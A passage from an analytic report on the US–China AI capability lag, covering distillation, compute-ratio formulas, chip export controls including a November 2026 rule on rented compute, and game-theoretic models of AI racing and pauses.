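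Even if every accusation is true, how much a distillation campaign helped a follower depends on its size and timing. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude, which could have helped its models considerably. The 16,000 requests in the two-day peak that OpenAI described would have yielded only 0.8 billion tokens, even at a generous 50,000 tokens per request. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the peak, so those requests could only have helped later models.

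*China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, offers indirect evidence about the lag. It argues that Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because each release follows a cycle of distillation. But the formula also gives a steady lag, without distillation, when the compute ratio and the growth rate are steady. With a 16-fold ratio and fast-growing budgets on both sides, that lag is eight months, close to the average Epoch AI measured.

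A better test would be to see what happens when copying gets harder. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If distillation is the main reason followers stay close, their lag should grow over the next few releases. The test is imperfect because the Chinese companies reportedly turned to OpenAI when Claude became harder to copy.

### Will the gap close or widen?

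Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson of MIT argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that the gap between leaders and followers will eventually close (summarized in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *AI*, 2026). They compare a leader whose training budget grows 3.6× a year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 every year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The leader's model pulls away at first, but each further increase in compute lowers its loss by less, and the meek developer's model gradually catches up.

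With the scaling law from the background section, the gap in loss is

gap = A × (meek compute^(−α) − leader's compute^(−α))

where both quantities are effective compute. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap must close in the end. When it starts to close depends heavily on α. If cheaper chips and better methods together raise effective compute 4.5× a year, the gap keeps widening for almost ten years at Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, but for only about three at an exponent of 0.15.

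The lag can grow even as the gap in loss shrinks and the two models become harder to tell apart. In this example, the compute ratio grows 3.6× a year without limit, so the lag keeps growing. The meek developer takes 3.4 years to match a capability that the leader reaches in year four, and 8.5 years to match one from year ten.

Which of these matters depends on how the model is used. A model that is years behind may be good enough for drafting letters. A small difference in reliability can decide the outcome of a contest between attackers and defenders, or of a long task where every step has to succeed. The MIT researchers acknowledge that their argument may fail in adversarial settings, or where models learn from synthetic data and go beyond imitating people.

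Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the gap could widen. In its account, a lead in compute leads to better methods, because experiments take compute and developers increasingly use their best models to help develop the next ones. Anthropic believes the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stops chip smuggling, offshore access and distillation. Anthropic competes with the companies it wants to restrict, so its forecast needs an independent check.

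The formula gives a rough estimate of the lag. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightens its restrictions. With growth of 15× a year, that ratio gives a lag of 11 months. With 4.5×, a more realistic rate for a follower that cannot copy, the lag is 19 months. The forecast is therefore possible, but a lag in the upper half of its range would require the restrictions to stop most copying as well as limit chips. Chinese budgets would also have to grow slowly, since a follower whose spending grows 3.5× a year would again lag by only about ten months.

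Epoch AI, which has no such commercial interest, thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and is uncertain about the longer run. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. For the next few years, a gap that doesn't narrow much seems a better forecast than convergence. The convergence argument is more persuasive for tasks with a ceiling, where the leader eventually can't improve any further.

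### Dating the 32-step attack

AISI reported in May 2026 that the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview had passed the 50% threshold on The Last Ones. With AISI's lag of four to seven months, the first open-weight model would pass it between September and December 2026. With Epoch AI's lag of six to seven months, that would happen in November or December.

Both forecasts take a lag measured on past models and apply it to a capability that arrived in an unusually large jump. AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag is instead nine to 11 months, in line with the ECI trends for Chinese developers, followers would arrive between February and April 2027. A sensible planning range therefore runs from September 2026 to April 2027. The early end matters more for defenders, because preparing too late would hurt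 them more than preparing too soon.

In July 2026, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed at most once in ten attempts only about 1% of the time, so Kimi K3 almost certainly falls short of the 50% threshold. But if its true rate is 10%, an attacker who can make seven attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success. For that attacker, the capability became available to download little more than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Measured by average steps completed, Kimi K3 lagged by about five months, the time since the release of Opus 4.6.

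Defenders can use the lag to prepare if the leader gives them early access. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed more security flaws in a single month with Mythos Preview than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. But a fix protects only people who have installed it. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each.

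## Working out what export controls change

In the lag formula, an export control raises R, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, by keeping chips from the follower. The follower then reaches the same capability later. The added delay depends on how many chips the control stops, which is hard to tell from the text of a rule. The American rules on AI chips have also changed almost every year.

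### From the first ban to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. The rule also covered supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Its limits depended partly on how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could still sell China the H800, which did this more slowly. A year later BIS switched to limits based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size. It also extended licensing to 43 countries to catch resellers, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS tightened the rules again in December 2024.

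The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a worldwide licence requirement, with a top tier of 18 countries, and a separate control on the weights of advanced models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a chip with the H100's computing speed and more memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments of half the volume sold to American customers. Officials apparently hoped that controlled sales would slow China's drive to make its own chips while newer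 chips stayed off limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

By May 2026 Beijing had told domestic companies to buy Chinese-made AI hardware, as The Decoder's *Tencent plans to ramp up AI spending* (2026) reported. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for the H200, but about 600,000 of the chips were still in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. An analyst who counted approved sales as Chinese compute would have greatly overestimated it.

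### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies could also rent computing time on chips in other countries. BIS's 2023 rule barred exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China, but it didn't specify whether renting out computing time counted. Data centres serving Chinese customers then multiplied in Southeast Asia (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

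An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes most of that gap. Its main clause requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies headquartered in China or another listed country (National Law Review, 2026). The rule covers customers from 22 countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing*, 2026).

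TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s. Those chips could repeat the DeepSeek-V3 run in about five months. Running at a third of peak speed, they would need nearly 13 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the low estimate for Mythos Preview.

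As worded, the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share workloads, so a company could apparently rent just under 758 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would help somewhat with inference but very little with frontier training.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), anyone who holds the chips must comply, including an operator that never imported them. An existing site that takes on a large Chinese customer also needs a licence. If an operator can't or won't identify its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. Operators that already had large Chinese customers get 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027.

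The rule exempts computing power used only in commercial recommender systems, the software that ranks videos or products for users. The operator or supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless the recipient belongs to a US company and the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also tightens checks on chip factories that make advanced chips for Chinese designers, and it formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

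The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent computing power in Virginia. Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that BIS has few ways to restrict this, because a sale from one company to another within the country is not an export.

The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS used to advise that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it authority over such sales but that Congress has not passed. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording already prohibited these rentals, although companies had built data centres on the assumption that they were allowed.

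### From a share of compute to months of delay

If a control removes a share s of a country's compute, the country keeps 1 − s of it. To return to the level it would have had, its compute has to grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − s). The time this takes is

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − share removed)) ÷ ln(yearly compute growth)

Rented chips make up about a third of the Chinese compute suitable for frontier training. If the rule removed all the rented chips, and Chinese compute grows 2.5× a year, the delay would be ln(1.5) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.44 years, or a little over five months. The growth rate is an assumption, chosen to match how fast the computing power of newly sold chips has been rising worldwide.

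| Share of compute removed | Delay at 1.5× yearly growth | At 2.5× | At 3.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 25% | 9 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 33% | 12 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 50% | 21 months | 9 months | 7 months |

Losing the same share of computing power delays a country far longer if its computing power is growing slowly than if it is growing quickly, so an error in the growth rate can matter more than an error in the share lost.

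In the formula, the control is a one-time cut in compute, after which growth continues as before. A control may instead slow growth. If Chinese compute grew 2× a year instead of 2.5×, the delay would start at zero and grow by about three months for every year the control stayed in force.

China could reduce the rule's effect by replacing the chips it could no longer rent. It has about 3.6 million H100-equivalents usable for frontier training, of which it rents 1.2 million. If it lost all the rented chips but reversed its own import policy, let in the 600,000 H200s from Hong Kong and put them in large clusters, the net loss would be a sixth instead of a third, and the delay would fall from five months to less than two and a half.

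### How much China rents, and how much the rule will stop

Estimates of the rented share vary. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts it at nearly a quarter of China's compute, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk estimated more than a third in April 2026 and about a fifth in November. The November figure comes from a new model, so the drop doesn't mean that Chinese companies were renting less. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, whose tenants are probably Chinese, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October.

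If computing power grows 2.5× a year, losing a fifth of it causes a delay of about three months, and losing a third causes a delay of about five. The one-third figure is better for estimating the effect on frontier training, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than domestic ones. Chinese developers use restricted chips for their best work. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers. The developers could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

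No rule stops everything it covers. A simple way to allow for this is

share removed = rented share × scope × (1 − approval rate) × (1 − leakage)

Scope is the fraction of rented compute that the rule covers, the approval rate is the fraction of covered compute that BIS licenses, and leakage is the fraction of refused compute that customers obtain anyway. Suppose the rule covers 90% of the rented third, BIS approves 20% of that, and 30% of the refused compute leaks. The rule then stops half of the rented compute, or 17% of the total, and the delay is about two and a half months.

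ChinaTalk's fuller model estimates how long the rule delays China's frontier-usable compute from reaching a given level. About half of the spread in its results comes from uncertainty about how much rented compute the rule will stop. By the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute stopped adds a little over a month to the delay.

If that rate holds throughout, stopping all the rented compute would delay China by almost a year, about twice the five months from the simple formula. The two estimates would agree if Chinese frontier compute grew only about 1.6× a year, or if the rented share would otherwise have risen to well over half by 2028. The research firm SemiAnalysis had expected overseas leasing by China's large cloud companies only to double by 2029, so slower growth in Chinese frontier compute probably explains more of the difference than a rising rented share.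 Five months is the more sensible upper estimate for the period just after the rule took effect.

ChinaTalk finds that the rule covers nearly all of the visible rented compute, but the exception for recommender systems could narrow that coverage. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance has an obvious use for recommender systems but also trains frontier models, so BIS will have to decide what counts as exclusive use and find a way to verify it.

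The approval rate is unknown, because BIS has promised only to review applications case by case. It has already been somewhat strict about purchases. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, almost as much compute as China rents in total, BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

Leakage may be easier to limit than the size of the trade suggests, at least at first, because three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. But middlemen could move the business elsewhere. A consultant quoted by Hindustan Times names Japan and Kazakhstan as possible places to lease.

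### Early reports from Chinese developers

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. In a Reuters report published by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, an unnamed source blamed the delay partly on American developers' safeguards against distillation and said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule can explain little of the delay so far, because it took effect in the month the model was due and gave existing rental contracts another 90 days.

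Moonshot has more to lose because it prefers to train with overseas providers. One person familiar with its operations said that a complete cut-off could lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. At 2.5× annual growth, a six-month delay is equivalent to losing 37% of a company's compute. If Moonshot lost three-quarters of its compute, the same formula would give a delay of 18 months, so its internal estimate may be optimistic. The company has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too.

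*Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training the next version of the company's Hunyuan model would take longer. The company also said its cloud business would be unaffected because it mostly runs inference, for which a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips is enough. Executives have an incentive to reassure investors, so the admission about training is more credible than the assurance about the cloud.

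Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said it was too early to know the effect on the company's Qwen models. He expects cloud growth to slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. He also said chips from T-Head, Alibaba's chip division, could already train very large models. Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026) reports that the next Qwen is training on them. Global Times is a state newspaper, and neither report says how many chips Alibaba has or how efficiently they run.

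Stockpiles delay the effects of export controls, so calm statements from companies soon after a new rule are weak evidence that it has failed. In May 2025 Lau said Tencent had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*, but eighteen months later he was predicting delays. Alibaba and ByteDance also have large stocks of Nvidia chips, while smaller companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and depend on new models to attract funding.

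The next round of model releases should help separate the effect of the rule from that of the distillation safeguards. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant, as saying that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more heavily on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on its chips. Moonshot and Alibaba should therefore fall behind the other two after February 2027 if the rule is the main obstacle, whereas all four should slow down if the safeguards are.

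### Why capability slips less than compute

A five-month delay in compute may delay a capability by less than five months, because the follower's methods keep improving while it waits for chips. Capability depends on effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If physical compute grows 2.5× a year and methods improve 10× a year, effective compute grows 25× a year, and losing a third of it delays the follower by ln(1.5) ÷ ln(25), or 0.13 years, which is about a month and a half. If methods improve 3× a year, the delay is about two and a half months.

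These figures assume that the control doesn't affect the follower's methods. But experiments to improve methods also need chips, and a developer that can't copy others has to run more of its own. If the quality of its methods depended entirely on its own experimental compute, its methods would fall behind by as much as its compute, and the capability would arrive the full five months late. Losing a third of its compute therefore delays a capability by one and a half to five months, with the low end more likely for a developer that can still learn from stronger models.

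Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Lin that safeguards against distillation mostly affect post-training, and therefore intermediate releases, while the limits on remote access affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models. So a company could keep releasing better versions of an old base model for some time, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and, in late November, GLM-5.4.

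Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the capability gap could widen to nine months, from three to six. It attributes the increase mainly to the distillation safeguards, so adding a full compute delay would be reasonable only if the two obstacles affect different parts of development.

For the 32-step network attack, the rule barely changes the early end of the planning range. Without the rule, followers were expected to pass the 50% threshold between September 2026 and April 2027, and a model that needed only more post-training could still pass it on time. The late end moves to between June and September 2027. Once someone publishes a model that passes the threshold, the rule offers little protection, because an attacker can run a single copy on far fewer than 758 H100s.

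### The dispute over controls

David Feith made the case for controls in testimony that the Hudson Institute published in June 2026. He argued that frontier AI increasingly rewards access to vast amounts of compute and that China cannot make enough of its own. He warned that Nvidia's best chips could be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Chinese executives partly confirm the shortage. According to Hindustan Times, Wu has said that Alibaba's deficit in computing power could get worse over the next two years.

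Controls are not the only cause of the shortage. Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers also lack capital. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. An estimate of the controls' effect should therefore compare China's compute with what its companies could have afforded without them. Comparing it with the American total would wrongly include the difference caused by China's lower spending.

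Opponents reply that controls speed up the industry they are meant to slow. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) observes that Chinese chip production accelerated while the controls were in force, and that scarcity probably encouraged developers to find more efficient methods. Lau makes the same prediction about chips. The bank UBS expects domestic makers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But that share would rise even with flat Chinese output if imports collapsed. Delay depends on the number of chips and their speed, and CXMT, a Chinese maker of advanced memory, can so far use only a fifth of what it produces.

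The timing of the H200 episode also weakens the claim that American sales would have slowed Chinese substitution. Beijing held those chips at the border because it wanted companies to buy domestic ones. It seems set on self-sufficiency whatever Washington allows, so export controls probably add less to that effort than their critics fear. The efficiency argument is stronger, although American developers can adopt any method that a Chinese company publishes.

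A less obvious drawback of the November rule is that it gives up some of Washington's influence over Chinese companies. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open on purpose, because renting shows it what those companies are doing, keeps customers for American technology and lets it threaten to cut off access later. If a Chinese developer moves to Huawei's chips at home, Washington can't cut it off and will find it harder to observe.

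Enforcement may matter more than any of these arguments. According to a note issued with the rule, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement within the government. The Commerce Department now has to apply the rule, and ChinaTalk doubts it will do so consistently. Some companies acted at once. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Companies could become less cautious if BIS approves most applications or a court finds that it lacked the authority to issue the rule.

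Before the rule came out, Chinese officials warned that further curbs would disrupt global supply chains, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Commerce afterwards promised unspecified "countermeasures" to protect China's sovereignty, security and development. If China tightened its existing export controls on raw materials enough to slow chip production for American developers, R would fall again, this time because the leader had less compute.

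## Judging the pressure to race

A contest becomes a race when whoever finishes first gains something the others don't, at least two parties have a real chance of finishing first, and caution slows a party down. A developer risks little by being careful if it has no close rival or wouldn't lose much by coming second. An export control that delays a follower by a few months gives the leader time, which it can use for testing and security or to get further ahead.

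Several researchers have built formal models of this choice. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the resulting disaster probabilities are not forecasts. The models are more useful for working out how the pressure to race changes when a lead grows, a competitor drops out or copying gets cheaper.

### Safety as a handicap

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that can gain speed by giving up safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. Its safety level is its chance of success, and failure is a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

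Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ with a safety level of s. The runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, it can expect s × (1 − e). It stays behind as long as that is at least as good, so the highest safety level the leader can afford is

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

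up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would reduce that chance to 40%.

Compute affects the race by raising a developer's capability. A developer with many more chips than its rivals has a larger lead and can be more careful. The maximum capability, µ, also matters, because when developers differ widely in capability, cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

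The model's least intuitive result is about information. With µ = 2 and enmity of 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut back on safety than a team that knows nothing about its rivals' progress and has to plan for an average case. Public benchmarks and estimates of rivals' chips could therefore make a race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

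### When acceleration pays

The teams in that model are already racing. In the RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) ask when two countries would choose to race. The race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses either to keep a baseline pace or to accelerate and put less effort into reducing risk.

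The first country to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for the risk of misuse, loss of control or war. When the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

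Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and x is 0.3. A country that accelerates alone then gains 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If c is 1, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and each can expect 6, although each could have expected 7 if both had held back. If c is 2, neither gains by accelerating while the other stays at the baseline, but each would still accelerate if it expected the other to. In that case, reliable information about the rival's pace can keep both at the baseline.

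Compute affects x, because a country that can't get more chips has less to gain from trying to accelerate. Easy copying affects B. If it raises B from 4 to 7, the gain from accelerating alone falls to 0.6. When c is 1, that gain is smaller than c, so the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

The 32-step network attack has a high B. About three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open-weight model completed the attack once in ten attempts, so a state gains little lasting advantage from being the first able to carry it out. Automating AI research might be different, since the first developer to do it could use it to stay ahead.

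The model is pessimistic because it assumes that the shared cost is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no risk by responding in kind. If a second accelerating country made disaster much more likely, holding back could be the better response. A wider choice of actions can also lead to a worse outcome. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that mutual cooperation brings the most growth but that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium.

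### When a state gains from a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds the size of the lead as a factor. In its model, two states are developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. Each can race or pause to make its system safe. If a state races and wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. Pausing removes that risk but gives a racing rival a better chance of winning. The harm from a catastrophe is C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

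Suppose the winner takes everything and the two states are evenly matched. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning safely. A state that breaks the pause raises its chance of winning to 82% but risks catastrophe. With the paper's lower setting for uncertainty, the pause is worth keeping if C is above about 1.6.

Now suppose one state has a lead that gives it an 88% chance of winning when both pause. Breaking the pause would raise its chance only to 97%, so the leader prefers to keep the pause at any value of C. The follower could raise its chance from 12% to 38% by breaking the pause, so it keeps the pause only if C is above 3.6.

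| Lowest cost of catastrophe at which a state keeps a joint pause | States level | Leader, with an 88% chance | Follower, with a 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | any | 3.6 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | any | 2.2 |

In this model, a wider lead therefore makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, so a joint pause is harder to agree on. Anthropic's 2028 paper, by contrast, argues that productive talks with China on AI safety are most likely when the United States has a large advantage. A wider lead does make it more practical for the leader to pause alone. If the lead is twice as large again, the leader does best to pause even while the follower races, and it still wins 92% of the time.

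Trust matters most when the states are close. At parity, C would have to be above about 8.9 for a state to pause while its rival raced. If C were between 1.6 and 8.9, each state would keep to a joint pause but would race if it expected the other to.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states increasingly regard losing control as highly damaging, citing opinion polls, expert statements and government action since 2023. This is weak evidence of what the American and Chinese governments believe, and one of the cited actions, the 2023 US executive order, has since been revoked. The preprint also gives no way to convert months or chips into a lead, so an analyst can use it to find the direction of an effect but not to set a threshold.

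### Dividing compute between customers, research and safety

Compute plays its most direct role in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), which models competing companies. Each developer divides its compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. The model covers the transition from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of all compute going to capability research and 5% to safety, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both the duration and the risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

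Halving the share of compute used for research, from 50% to 25%, slows a developer only modestly, extending the 18 months to about 22. This is because quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, and the total stock of compute doubles every six months whatever the developer does.

A developer has reason to slow down if a month's delay reduces the danger enough. With N developers, the required monthly reduction is

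N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. The formula multiplies r by N because each developer bears only a fraction of the danger it adds. With three developers, it gives 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. If the industry set one pace for everyone, the requirement would be only 0.25% a month, because no company could get ahead by hurrying.

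| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

These results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Gan chose κ to make three racing developers put 50% of their compute into research, so the model can't be evidence that they would. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

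If only one of three developers cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry's main objection to restraint, which is that a company that slows down may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

In the same model, that objection is much weaker for short pauses than for long ones. Each month's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If one of three level developers arrives a month later than the others, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33% to 32%. If it arrives a year later, its chance falls to 17%. A company can therefore stop for a few weeks to fix a safety problem without any agreement and lose little of its chance, but for a year's pause it would need its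 rivals to stop too. Because a short pause makes so little difference to a company's chances, one company pausing briefly is weak evidence that the race has slowed.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

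In Gan's model, such an accord can reduce risk by increasing work on safety, but it doesn't slow the race. If every developer raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Developers would use part of the added safety to go faster and put all their remaining compute into research. With the same safety share and a common limit on research, the risk would be 4%.

This result assumes that the audits never delay anything. An auditor who could hold back a release until a company fixed a fault would slow that company down, but the accord gives auditors no such power. An agreement that limited speed might raise problems under competition law, because companies that jointly decide how fast to improve their products can look like a cartel.

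### How cost and lead size pull against each other

High costs reduce the number of teams racing. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues where everyone's capability is known, going from five teams to two reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 42%. In Gan's model, having fewer teams also reduces the chance of disaster.

The cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as that of Mythos Preview, falls every year, while the cost of developing the best model of the year keeps rising. Cheaper compute therefore mostly adds followers. It adds racers only if followers get close enough to win, or if the race is for a particular capability that a cheaper model can reach.

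A wide lead gives the leader time to be cautious. A leader that is seven months ahead can do up to seven months of extra testing before a follower catches up, if the follower's pace doesn't change. If followers then narrow the gap to three months by copying its work with little computing power, the leader loses most of that time. A leader that expects its lead to shrink may also feel pressure to use its advantage while it still has one.

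A lead eases the pressure to race only if it is over the rival a developer is worried about. Anthropic argues that a close contest with Chinese companies would push developers in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and would make governments reluctant to regulate. Both effects are plausible. But a 12- to 24-month American lead over China would not give Anthropic a lead over OpenAI or Google. Export controls can therefore ease the pressure on the US government while leaving American companies under as much pressure as before.

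Easy imitation narrows the lead, which reduces caution, but it also makes coming second less harmful, which reduces the reason to race. In Armstrong's formula, halving both the lead and the enmity leaves the leader's safety unchanged, since 0.3 ÷ 1 and 0.15 ÷ 0.5 are both 0.3. Caution increases only if imitation reduces the stakes faster than it reduces the lead. That is more likely for a product that both sides can sell than for a weapon that one side can use against the other.

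### When a temporary lead becomes permanent

All these models assume a value for being first. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), another RAND study, examines whether a temporary lead in AGI would grow into lasting economic dominance. Its model tracks the gaps between two economies in technology, AI use and hardware. Each gap tends to close as the follower imitates and invests, but a gap in one area can also widen the others.

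Sytsma identifies three ways for a lead to grow. Better AI may directly speed up the development of still better AI. Wider use may produce data that improves the technology, which encourages wider use. Or the leader may spend its extra income on more chips, which earn it more income. Where hardware is plentiful, the loop between use and technology takes over when

learning from use × effect of technology on use > fading of the technology lead × fading of the lead in use

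If both feedbacks are 0.9 and both leads fade at a rate of 0.2 a year, the product of the feedbacks (0.81) is larger than the product of the fade rates (0.04), so the gap widens. If the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both leads fade at a rate of 0.25 a year, the products are 0.005 and 0.063, so the follower catches up.

In 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, the follower caught up in about a fifth. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on how Sytsma chose the values. He drew the rate at which a technology lead grows or fades evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the lead was self-reinforcing from the start in five-eighths of the runs. That was true of 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap.

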